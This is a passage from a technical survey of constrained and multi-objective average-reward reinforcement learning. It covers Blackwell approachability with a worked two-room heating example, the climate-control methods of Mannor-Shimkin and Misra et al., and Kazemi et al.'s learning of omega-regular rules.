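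| Max-min method | 2 to 16 | 1 | Discounted sums | Learned multipliers |
| e-COP | 1 | Up to 2 | Totals over an episode | Penalties |

ACPO's local problem could take several goals with little extra work, although the following version is a sketch and nobody has tested it here. Give each goal a gradient $g_k$ based on average-reward advantages and solve

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{u,\,b}\quad & b\\
\text{subject to}\quad & w_k\,g_k^\top u\ge b\quad\text{for every goal } k,\\
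& e_j+a_j^\top u\le0\quad\text{for every limit } j,\\
& \tfrac12u^\top Hu\le\zeta.
\end{aligned}$$

The problem is still convex, with $K+m+1$ multipliers. If the current policy meets its limits, leaving it unchanged is allowed and gives $b=0$, so the solution's $b$ is never negative and no goal should get worse. Zhang and Ross's theorem then limits how much any goal can actually fall, by the same formula as for a cost.

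Such an agent stops at the first policy where no small change improves every goal. The server's goals are to finish jobs and save electricity, and every feasible policy is already safe Pareto optimal, so the agent stops where it starts. The designer would still have to choose the compromise between the goals, for example with the smooth Tchebycheff score.

### Preference training for language models

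The thesis also applies constraints to language models, which companies often train on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. An answer can be helpful but harmful, and a single score for both can hide the trade-off. The thesis's method, MOPO, maximises one kind of preference, such as helpfulness, while keeping the others above thresholds that the user sets. It estimates how much more or less likely each answer should be than under a reference model, then trains the language model to match those estimates.

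Changing the thresholds moves the model along the Pareto front, including to points between the corners. Agnihotri defines MOPO's goals and thresholds through preferences between answers, and the description of the method does not mention long-run averages per step. ACPO's guarantees therefore do not carry over to MOPO, although both methods maximise one quantity and limit the rest.

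## Building climate control against unpredictable weather

A building's climate controller has to keep comfort, humidity and energy use within limits, but these also depend on the weather and on what the occupants do. The methods described so far treat both as random, with fixed probabilities. A controller that learned those probabilities over several mild winters may break its limits in a cold one.

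*An Online Multiobjective Policy Gradient for Long-run Average-reward Markov Decision Process* (Misra, Bujorianu and Wisniewski, 2025) treats disturbances as the moves of an opponent who may choose the worst one every time. The controller must bring several long-run averages into a target set whatever the opponent does. This method can handle any number of limits but does not maximise any objective, so it again solves only part of the full problem. It builds on a 1956 theorem about repeated games.

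### Two rooms and one heater

In an invented example, an office has two meeting rooms, A and B, and can heat only one each hour. Every hour there is a meeting in one of the rooms, and the controller has to choose which room to heat before it knows where the meeting will be. A meeting in the unheated room adds 4 points of discomfort for that room. Each room's discomfort, averaged over all hours, may be at most 1 point.

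No fixed policy guarantees this. If the controller heats A with probability $p$, average discomfort in A is $4(1-p)$ when all the meetings are there, and average discomfort in B is $4p$ when they are all in B. Satisfying both limits would require $p$ to be at least 0.75 and at most 0.25. The best fixed choice, a coin toss, only guarantees that average discomfort in each room is at most 2. A predictable rule, such as heating the room that hosted the last meeting, does worse because the opponent can put every meeting in the cold room, and the two averages then add up to 4.

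The controller could meet both limits if it knew the share $q$ of meetings in A. Heating A with probability $q$ gives an average of $4q(1-q)$ in each room, which is never above 1.

*An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs* (Blackwell, 1956) showed that the controller can do without this knowledge in the long run. A set is approachable if some strategy brings the running average ever closer to it, whatever the opponent does. Blackwell proved that a closed convex set is approachable exactly when, for every random mixture of the opponent's moves, the controller has a response that puts the expected outcome in the set. With a single payoff, the minimax theorem of game theory implies that a fixed strategy can give the same guarantee. *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent* (Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan, 2010) explains that this fails for several payoffs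 in a single round, but that an adaptive strategy recovers the guarantee for the average over many rounds.

### Three steps of steering

At each step, Blackwell's strategy computes the average of all outcomes so far and finds its projection, the closest point in the target set. It then chooses the action with the best worst case in the direction of that point.

When the target is a list of upper limits, the projection lowers every average that is too high to its limit and leaves the others alone. The gap between the average and its projection is therefore the list of current excesses, here $e_A$ and $e_B$. The controller uses them as prices on discomfort in the two rooms. If it heats A with probability $p$, the expected priced discomfort is $4(1-p)e_A$ for a meeting in A and $4pe_B$ for a meeting in B. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at

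$$p=\frac{e_A}{e_A+e_B}.$$

Suppose the controller happens to heat A in the first hour and the meeting is in B. The next three hours might go like this:

| Hour | Heated | Meeting | Average so far (A, B) | Projection | Excess | Chance of heating A next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | (0, 4) | (0, 1) | (0, 3) | 0 |
| 2 | B | A | (2, 2) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1/2 |
| 3 | A | B | (1.33, 2.67) | (1, 1) | (0.33, 1.67) | 1/6 |
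| 4 | B | B | (1, 2) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |

After the first hour, only B is over its limit, so the controller is certain to heat B, and the opponent moves the meeting to A. The excesses are then equal, so the controller picks a room at random with equal probability. It picks the wrong one, and the distance to the target rises from 1.41 to 1.70. B's excess is now five times A's, so the controller heats B with probability 5/6. This time it picks the right room, and the distance falls to 1.

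Bad luck can raise the distance for a while, but not for long. Let $d_t$ be the distance after $t$ steps, and draw the line through the projection at right angles to the gap. The controller's choice puts the next expected outcome on this line or on its far side, whatever the opponent does. When the new average is written as a mixture of the old average and the new outcome, the cross term in the squared distance is therefore zero or negative, which leaves

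$$\mathbb{E}\big[(t+1)^2d_{t+1}^2\big]\le \mathbb{E}\big[t^2d_t^2\big]+R^2,$$

where $R$ is the largest possible distance between a single outcome and a projection. Adding up the steps gives an expected distance of at most $R/\sqrt t$. Kroer (2020), in *Blackwell Approachability and Regret Matching*, gives this proof for expected outcomes. In the example $R^2=17$, so the expected distance is at most 0.13 after 1,000 hours and 0.04 after 10,000. Perchet (2013), in *Approachability, Regret and Calibration*, shows that the average also converges in almost every run.

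The penalty weights play the same role as the multipliers in earlier sections, but they come directly from the past excess. Other ways of setting them also work. Abernethy and colleagues prove that any no-regret algorithm, meaning one that eventually does about as well as the best fixed choice in hindsight, can be converted into an approachability strategy. One such algorithm takes small gradient steps, like those that adjust the multipliers.

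### When a list of limits is feasible

With $m$ limits, the target set contains every vector whose coordinates satisfy $z_j\le d_j$. The set can also have other convex shapes, as in the greenhouse example from *A Geometric Approach to Multi-Criterion Reinforcement Learning* (Mannor and Shimkin, 2004), where the permitted humidity depends on the temperature.

For a list of limits, Blackwell's condition says that for all prices $y_1,\dots,y_m\ge0$,

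$$\min_p\max_w\ \sum_j y_j\,c_j(p,w)\ \le\ \sum_j y_jd_j,$$

where $p$ is the controller's random choice, $w$ is the opponent's move and $c_j$ is the expected cost. Without an opponent the maximum disappears, which leaves the Arizona section's test for contradictory limits.

Suppose the office tightens both limits to 0.9. With weights of 1 and 1, the left side is 2 and the right side is 1.8, so the limits are infeasible. An opponent who tosses a fair coin to place each meeting makes the two averages add up to 2 in the long run, whichever room the controller heats. The controller could easily meet both limits if all the meetings were in A, or if all were in B, so an engineer who tested only these two cases would wrongly conclude that the limits were feasible.

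If a closed convex set is not approachable, the opponent can keep the average a fixed distance away from it. Perchet reports that determining whether a set is approachable is NP-hard even when the set is a single point, so no efficient method is known for large games.

The controller can still use Blackwell's strategy without checking whether the target is approachable. Perchet proves that if it is not, the strategy brings the average to within the smallest distance of the target that any strategy could guarantee, and it doesn't require that distance as an input. With limits of 0.9, the distance is about 0.14, so the averages settle within that distance of the target.

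### Changing direction at a familiar state

A building stores heat, so a decision also affects later hours. If the controller changed its plan every hour, the full effect of any plan might never appear. In 1993, Shimkin and Shwartz extended Blackwell's theorem to Markov models with an opponent and known transition probabilities. Mannor and Shimkin added learning.

They pick one reference state, such as a particular temperature and humidity, and change direction only when the system returns to it. The controller then follows one policy until the next return. Let $\varphi(\pi,\sigma)$ be the expected total outcome of such a cycle divided by its expected length, when the controller uses policy $\pi$ and the opponent uses $\sigma$. For an average $x$ outside the target, let $C_x$ be its projection and $u_x$ the unit vector pointing from $x$ to $C_x$. The target is approachable if for every such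 $x$ there is a policy $\pi$ with

$$\big(\varphi(\pi,\sigma)-C_x\big)\cdot u_x\ge0\quad\text{for every }\sigma.$$

For convex targets the condition is also necessary.

Switching policies only at this state also removes the switching loss described in the section on learning within limits. A cycle that starts and ends in the same state has the same bias at both ends, so the two bias terms cancel.

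However, the system must keep returning to the reference state under every pair of policies, which is a strong assumption for a building. If the reference state is a room at 21 degrees and the controller turns off the heating in January, the room may not return to that temperature until spring.

Mannor and Shimkin give two learning algorithms. The first divides the possible directions into a finite grid and trains a separate learner for each. Their bound on the number of learners grows as $(1/\varepsilon)^k$, where $k$ is the number of averages and $\varepsilon$ is the precision. If the averages are comfort, humidity and energy use, ten times the precision could require 1,000 times as many learners. The second trains one learner at a time on the current direction for a fixed period, then starts afresh.

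In practice, a few directions may be enough. In the paper's greenhouse simulation, the controller chose one of three curves relating temperature to humidity, and the opponent chose a point on that curve to try to push the average out of the target. No stationary policy could guarantee meeting the target. With nine directions, the average approached the target in all three runs shown, each 100,000 steps long, and then moved mostly along the target's edge.

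Other work changes what the opponent knows or when the task ends. *Approachability in Stackelberg Stochastic Games with Vector Costs* (2014), by Kalathil, Borkar and Jain, has the controller move first and the opponent reply. This assumption is too pessimistic for the two rooms, since an opponent who sees which room is warm can always use the other. *Provably Efficient Algorithms for Multi-Objective Competitive RL* (2021) extends approachability to Markov games with learning, but only for episodic tasks.

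### From one state to a set of states

Misra and colleagues use a single policy with adjustable parameters, as in the robot section. An outer loop computes the running average, projects it onto the target and sets the direction. Between returns, an inner loop improves the policy in that direction with a policy gradient method, which adjusts the parameters to raise the average of the combined reward. They contrast this with Mannor and Shimkin's use of many parallel learners, though Mannor and Shimkin's second algorithm already avoided parallel learners. Their new contribution is a single policy that carries over from each direction to the next and can handle continuous states.

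The first version by Misra and colleagues, posted in November 2025, still required the system to return to one exact state. That does not work for most continuous systems, because a temperature will almost never return to exactly 21 degrees. The proof sketch also assumed that the gradient steps within a single cycle are enough to find the best policy for the new direction, although gradient methods usually need many cycles and can get stuck. In a later revision, they replace the single state with a set of states and bound the remaining distance to the target.

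The standard way to ensure that a system keeps returning to a set $C$ is a drift condition. It requires a function $V\ge0$, which measures how far the system is from $C$, such that under every action and every disturbance

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(x_{t+1})\mid x_t=x\big]\le V(x)-1\quad\text{for every }x\notin C.$$

Since $V$ falls by at least 1 per step on average and cannot go below zero, the system reaches $C$ from $x$ within $V(x)$ steps on average. The expected value of $V$ after a step from inside $C$ must also stay bounded, so that the system does not stray too far on average.

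For example, suppose a room loses half its deviation from 21 degrees every hour, and heating and weather together can shift its temperature by at most 2 degrees in either direction. A room that is $|x|$ degrees off is then at most $|x|/2+2$ degrees off an hour later. If $|x|$ is above 6, the deviation falls by at least 1 degree, so $V(x)=|x|$ satisfies the condition when $C$ contains all temperatures within 6 degrees of 21. The room therefore returns to $C$ whatever the controller and the weather do.

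A set has a cost, because a cycle may now start in a cool room and end in a warm one, and the bias terms no longer cancel. The following bound is a sketch based on Mannor and Shimkin's argument, not the theorem in the revised paper. Let $B$ be the largest difference in bias between two states in $C$, in any direction, and let every direction stay in force for at least $L$ steps before the controller changes it at a return to $C$. If imperfect learning costs at most $\varepsilon$ per step in the chosen direction, a cycle falls short of Blackwell's condition by at most $\varepsilon+B/L$ per step. Falling short by this much is the same as meeting the condition for a target that is larger by that amount on every side. Hence

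$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}\ \operatorname{dist}(\bar r_t,T)\le\varepsilon+\frac BL,$$

where $\bar r_t$ is the running average and $T$ the target.

In the room, each extra degree at the start adds $1+\frac12+\frac14+\dots=2$ degree-hours. The set is 12 degrees wide, so $B=24$. Keeping each direction for 240 hours reduces this part of the error to 0.1 degrees. The learning error is harder to control, since policy gradient methods are not guaranteed to find the best policy against the worst opponent.

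### The climate test

The November 2025 version tests the method on a simulated house, modelled on Mannor and Shimkin's greenhouse. The controller regulates temperature and relative humidity, which are so strongly correlated that it cannot adjust one without affecting the other. It doesn't know how they evolve. It chooses among three basic policies. Each policy corresponds to a line of possible outcomes, and the opponent picks the worst point on that line. The running average moves into the interior of the target set.

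This shows that the method can work on a small problem, but not how quickly it works in general or how often it fails. Misra and colleagues say their guarantees are only asymptotic, and they leave the question of how much experience the method needs to future work. The November version does not compare the method with others, but the revision adds four baselines.

Another problem is that the test averages temperature and humidity themselves, so a house that is at 12 degrees half the time and 30 degrees the other half counts as having a pleasant 21. To fix this, Mannor and Shimkin describe adding a coordinate that equals 1 whenever the temperature is outside the comfortable range and 0 otherwise. If the target requires this coordinate to average zero, the share of time the house spends outside that range must shrink to zero. This may make the target unapproachable, for example if the heater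 always overshoots and the cooler always undershoots.

### Which point in the target?

Approachability gives a stronger guarantee than most methods for constrained MDPs. The limits hold for the averages of the actual run, not just in expectation, even if the weather follows no fixed probabilities. Suppose past records showed that meetings were equally common in both rooms. A coin toss would then satisfy the linear programme, with an expected discomfort of 1 in each room. If all the meetings later moved to B, discomfort there would rise to 2 and stay there, whereas Blackwell's strategy would respond to the excess.

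Much of this advantage disappears if no disturbance is adversarial. Mannor and Shimkin note that in an ordinary MDP that keeps returning to the reference state, a stationary policy can reach any approachable target. Misra and colleagues argue that constrained MDPs may need methods that first learn a model, because Bellman's principle can fail. But ACPO, covered in the robot section, handles limits on long-run averages without learning the transition probabilities.

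The main drawback is that all points in the target count equally, so Blackwell's strategy allows any action once the average is inside. Park and colleagues' heating controller, by contrast, maximizes the comfort of the least comfortable floor within its energy limit. Misra and colleagues suggest using the Pareto optimal set as the target, but the designer would have to know that set beforehand. The set is also often a curved or bent surface and not convex, and Blackwell's simple response test applies only to convex targets.

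Mannor and Shimkin include a minimum reward in the target and raise it as far as possible. Each steering direction weights the costs against the reward, so it gives an upper bound on the reward the controller can guarantee, just as a multiplier does. The lowest of these bounds becomes the new minimum. The controller keeps exploring all the directions to improve its estimates.

"Multi-Objective Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning under Multiple Safety Constraints" tests its method on a queue with room for nine messages, where the reward falls as the queue grows and the average service rate is limited. There is no opponent, so this is a constrained MDP with one objective and one constraint. With limits of 0.55, 0.65 and 0.75, the estimated best rewards are 3.45, 3.92 and 4.02. The last estimate is too low, because under the paper's transition probabilities, a controller that always serves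 fast, except on about 24% of the steps when the queue is empty, meets the limit of 0.75 and earns about 4.29. A coarse grid of directions can only make the estimate too high, so the error must come from the learners.

Against an opponent, the controller can guarantee only its worst-case reward, which may be far below what the actual weather allows. Opportunistic approachability addresses this for repeated games without states by shrinking the target when the opponent uses only some of the possible mixtures. Bernstein and colleagues introduced it in 2014, and *Efficient Opportunistic Approachability* (2026) develops it further. In the office, if the probability that a meeting is in A is always at least 90%, the response from the start of this section gives at most $4\times0.9\times0.1=0.36$ in each room, and the controller can steer towards that instead of 1.

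A stronger guarantee, earning as much as the best fixed policy chosen with hindsight from those that meet the limits on average, is impossible in general. For repeated decisions with one limit, *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) proves that, at least for mixtures with rational proportions, the achievable benchmarks lie below the convex hull of the hindsight reward, which is the highest convex function that never exceeds it. This sharpens an earlier result by Mannor and colleagues.

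Suppose the best reward within an energy limit is 1 in mild weather, 0 in cold weather and 0.8 when the two are equally common. At an equal mixture, the convex hull of these rewards is at most 0.5. If the mild weather comes first and the controller earns the full 1, it may have no energy left for the cold. To reach 0.8 overall, it would have to save energy during the mild weather, and it would then earn less than 1 if the cold never came.

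## A rule that comes first and a reward that comes second

Blackwell's strategy treats every point in its target as equally good. A designer may instead want an agent to obey a rule as reliably as possible, then earn as much reward as it can without becoming less reliable. In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues show how to learn such a policy without resets. The rule concerns events over an infinite run, and the reward is a long-run average. The method has one reward and no numerical limits, so it covers only part of the full problem.

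### Rules about endless runs

A delivery robot might have to keep returning to its charger. Such a rule is omega-regular if a Büchi automaton can check it. The automaton has finitely many states and reads one label, such as "charger" or "depot", at each step of the run. Some of its transitions are accepting, and a run satisfies the rule if these occur infinitely often. Every rule in linear temporal logic, a standard language for specifying how machines should behave, is omega-regular.

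The automaton for the charger rule needs only one state, and each visit to the charger is an accepting transition. If the robot must repeatedly collect a parcel at the depot and then take it to the office, the automaton needs two states, one for each leg of the trip. The robot's best move in the corridor then depends on the automaton's state, so the agent learns in a product MDP, whose states combine a system state with an automaton state.

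Some automata also require the agent to guess. Under the rule "from some point on, stay in the office for good or stay out of it for good", the agent chooses when to commit the automaton to one of the two options, and which one.

### Turning the rule into an average reward

The obvious translation, a reward of 1 for each accepting transition and 0 otherwise, may prevent an agent that learns in a single run from ever finding the better option. If the agent commits to staying in the office, the automaton can never switch to the other option. The robot can still go anywhere, but the product is no longer communicating.

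Kazemi and colleagues add a reset action, which returns the automaton to its first state and leaves the robot where it is. Each reset earns a negative reward $c$. A policy that resets in a fraction $p$ of steps has an average of at most

$$pc+(1-p),$$

which is negative if $c<-1/p$. A policy that never resets earns at least 0. Let $p_{\min}$ be the lowest reset frequency among the deterministic stationary policies that keep resetting. If $c$ is below $-1/p_{\min}$, the best policy resets only finitely often. If its average is positive, accepting transitions continue for ever after the last reset.

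A designer cannot calculate $p_{\min}$ without the transition probabilities, so choosing $c$ takes trial and error. Naik and colleagues' objection to critical discount factors applies here too.

The agent learns by differential Q-learning, which keeps a table of values $Q(s,a)$ and an estimate $\bar r$ of the best average reward. After a step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, it computes

$$\delta=r-\bar r+\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a),$$

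then adds $\alpha\delta$ to $Q(s,a)$ and $\eta\alpha\delta$ to $\bar r$, where $\alpha$ and $\eta$ are step sizes. The agent does not estimate transition probabilities, and it tracks the automaton's state as it goes, so nobody has to build the product in advance.

### Tests without resets

Kazemi and colleagues compared their translation with two earlier ones that use discounted rewards, by Hahn and colleagues and by Bozkurt and colleagues. On each of ten test problems, they tried 200 random settings of the learning parameters per method and trained for 10 million steps without resetting the system. On many problems, no setting of the earlier methods produced a policy with any chance of satisfying the rule. On every problem, at least one setting of the new method produced a policy that satisfied the rule with certainty.

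The earlier methods assume resets, and with resets they worked on all ten problems. These are some of the training times in seconds, after tuning by hand:

| Problem | States in the product | New method, no resets | Hahn, with resets | Bozkurt, with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| frozenSmall | 64 | 0.99 | 20.23 | 9.88 |
| grid5x5 | 100 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 1.02 |
| adverse | 507 | 8.51 | 7.09 | 12.56 |
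| doublegrid | 5,183 | 16.43 | 3.45 | 3.09 |
| busyRingMC4 | 15,426 | 6.08 | 3.94 | 2.33 |

The new method was fastest on three of the ten problems and tied for fastest on another. On the two largest, doublegrid and busyRingMC4, it took 5.3 and 2.6 times as long as the fastest method. All the tests use tabular learning, and Kazemi and colleagues leave neural networks to future work.

### Adding the reward

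Suppose the robot also earns 1 for every step it works at a bench, and nothing while it travels or charges. If it repeatedly works for $k$ steps and then takes two steps to go to the charger and back, its average is $k/(k+2)$, which is 0.99 for $k=198$. No fixed $k$ gives an average of 1. But if the robot makes each spell of work longer than the last, like the guard with two sites, its average tends to 1 and it still visits the charger infinitely often. The best policy therefore needs unbounded memory.

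To get close with finite memory, Kazemi and colleagues add one bit to the product. While the bit is 0, the agent earns the ordinary reward, and at each step the bit switches to 1 with a small probability $\beta$. While the bit is 1, every reward is lower than any the agent could earn with the bit at 0. An accepting transition switches the bit back. Resetting the bit or the automaton carries a large penalty. For any $\varepsilon>0$, if $\beta$ is small enough and the penalty large enough, every optimal deterministic stationary policy in this product satisfies the rule with the highest possible probability and has an average reward within $\varepsilon$ of the best.

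A second theorem removes the $\varepsilon$ by letting $\beta$ shrink to zero during the run. As stated, it allows any sequence that tends to zero, but some shrink too fast. If $\beta$ is $1/(t+1)^2$ at step $t$, the expected number of switches to 1 over the infinite run is below 0.65. The robot would eventually stay at the bench forever and break the rule. With $1/(t+1)$, the switches never stop, but they become so rare that they don't lower the average reward.

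In seven tests with up to 896 product states, the learned policies satisfied the rule with probability 1. The average reward was within 0.004 of the best on five problems and 0.1 below it on another. On the bench-and-charger problem, the average reward was 0.999 out of 1. With $\beta$ fixed at 0.05, the default in these tests, the robot would work for 20 steps between trips and average only about 0.91. The reported figure therefore probably comes from a smaller or shrinking $\beta$. The tests included no competing method.

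Following the charger rule doesn't reduce the robot's reward in the long run, but it does little to protect the battery. A robot that charges after 10 steps, then 100, then 1,000 and so on satisfies the rule, but its battery would soon be flat. "Charge at least every 200 steps" would protect the battery, but the method can't handle that rule.

### Why "never enter this room" fails

The automaton checks only what happens after the last reset, so the earlier part of the run must not affect whether the rule is satisfied. Kazemi and colleagues therefore require the rule to be absolutely live, which means that at least one run satisfies it, and any run that satisfies it still does after any finite stretch of behaviour is added at the beginning.

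| Rule | Absolute liveness? |
|---|---|
| Visit the charger again and again | Yes |
| Visit the depot at least once | Yes |
| From some point on, stay out of the server room | Yes |
| Start at the charger or visit the depot at some point | No |
| Never enter the server room | No |
| Charge at least every 200 steps | No |

If a robot's run never enters the server room, adding one step inside the room at the start makes the run break the rule, and nothing the robot does later can repair it. If a designer used the translation anyway, the robot could enter the room once, reset the automaton and earn 1 at every later step. The single penalty would not affect the long-run average, so this robot would score as well as one that never entered.

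The rule "start at the charger or visit the depot at some point" also fails, even though the robot can always satisfy it by going to the depot. A run that starts at the charger and never reaches the depot satisfies the rule, but adding one step in the corridor at the beginning makes the run violate it.

"Never enter the server room" is a safety rule, meaning that every violation happens at some finite time and cannot be undone. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (2026) notes that a long-run average ignores any finite beginning, so in a communicating MDP, an agent that breaks a safety rule can return to its starting state and still achieve the same averages. A reward that depends only on the system's states and actions therefore cannot make obeying the rule strictly better. Even requiring the long-run share of time in the room to be zero is weaker than requiring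 the agent to stay out from some point on, because it allows visits that become rarer but never stop.

### What memory adds

A reward with memory can express such a rule. The designer adds a bit that records whether the robot has ever entered the room, and sets the reward to 1 per step until it does, as with the traps in the first section.

Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) prove in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* that this works for every omega-regular rule. They use a reward machine, which has finite memory and sets each reward according to the past. Their example is a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once. If the reward doesn't depend on the past, a car that visits once and then stays at home gets the same average reward as one that never leaves home. A reward machine that tracks whether the car has made no visits, one or more can give a reward only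 after exactly one visit.

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) had left the general question open in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*. They showed that a machine that takes only the labels as input cannot do this even for "again and again". Le and colleagues' machine also takes the system's states and actions as input.

As with the traps, the product is generally multichain. A robot that learns in a single run may enter the server room on its first day and earn 0 from then on, whatever it does. Le and colleagues' algorithm therefore uses a simulator. It solves a series of discounted problems with discount factors $1-1/k$, to increasing accuracy. With probability 1, all its policies are optimal from some $k$ onwards, but that $k$ can't be bounded without further knowledge of the system.

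### When one reward is not enough

Strict priority is also called lexicographic, because it compares policies the way a dictionary orders words. A later goal matters only if all earlier goals tie. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, derive such preferences from the axioms of expected utility theory. Two of the axioms matter here:

- Independence: if A is better than B, then an even gamble between A and C is better than an even gamble between B and C, and the same holds for other odds.
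- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

If preferences satisfy both axioms and two more basic ones, a single number can represent them. Hausner proved in 1954 that without Continuity, a list of numbers in strict priority represents them instead.

Shakerinava and colleagues study an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes an option worse than every safe one. If A and B are both safe and A is better, a gamble between A and the disaster is worse than B when the disaster has any chance of happening, and better than B when it has none. No gamble is exactly as good as B, so Continuity fails. A single reward can't reproduce this. If A is worth 10, B is worth 5 and the disaster is worth −1,000,000, the agent will accept a risk of almost 5 in a million to get A instead of B. A bigger penalty lowers this threshold but never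 brings it to zero.

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that, with discounting, no single reward on states and actions ranks all policies as strict priority or a numerical limit does, except in degenerate cases. But they also point out that every deterministic stationary policy is optimal under some reward. Kazemi and colleagues can use a single reward because they need it only to identify the best policy, not to reproduce the whole ranking. They also add memory and adapt $\beta$ and the penalties to the MDP.

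### Why limits are harder on stationary policies

Numerical limits violate Independence as well as Continuity. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) explains that mixing in a safe option can make an infeasible policy feasible. Suppose average cost may be at most 0.5. Policy X earns 10 at a cost of 0.8 and policy Y earns 5 at a cost of 0.5, so Y is better because X breaks the limit. If each is mixed equally with a policy that earns 0 at a cost of 0.2, the mixture with X earns 5 at a cost of 0.5 and the mixture with Y earns 2.5, so the order reverses.

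Strict priority satisfies the Independence axiom. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that when all discount factors are below 1, some deterministic stationary policy is optimal from every starting state. In each state, the agent discards the actions that are not optimal for the first goal, which leaves an ordinary MDP for the second.

Their theorem does not cover long-run averages, but the polytope of occupancy measures gives a similar result. The occupancy measures that are best on the first average form a face of the polytope. Some corner of that face is best on the second average among them, and it is also a corner of the polytope. In a weakly communicating MDP, every corner comes from some deterministic stationary policy, so strict priority between two averages needs neither randomness nor memory. A limit can instead require randomisation or, as in the guard example, leave no stationary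 policy optimal. The charger rule needs memory despite its strict priority because "infinitely often" is not a condition on an average.

### Any amount of the second goal for a sliver of the first

Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that under strict priority, an infinitesimal gain on the first goal outweighs a large gain on the second. Suppose a delivery robot can follow one policy that makes 50 deliveries a day with one collision per 10,000 trips, or another that makes one delivery a day with one collision per 10,001 trips. If avoiding collisions comes first, the robot must choose the second policy. The researchers conclude that strict priority suits only goals that nobody would trade off, which may be uncommon in practice.

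Learning makes the problem worse because policies' estimated values for the first goal are almost never exactly equal, so random errors can decide between policies and the second goal hardly counts. A 2015 algorithm by Wray and colleagues gives each goal some slack, but this turns the first goal into a numerical limit. Strict priority without slack is a limit set at the best achievable value. No policy can exceed that value, so the Slater condition fails, and the learning guarantees that depend on it no longer hold.

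This objection mostly does not apply to Kazemi and colleagues' rules. In a communicating MDP, the highest probability of satisfying an absolute-liveness rule is either 0 or 1. If it is 1, all the policies that achieve it tie, and the agent chooses among them by reward. If it is 0, every policy ties, and the agent maximises its reward as if there were no rule. For example, if a rule requires a robot to keep visiting both its charger and a permanently locked storeroom, no policy can satisfy it, so the robot may never charge.
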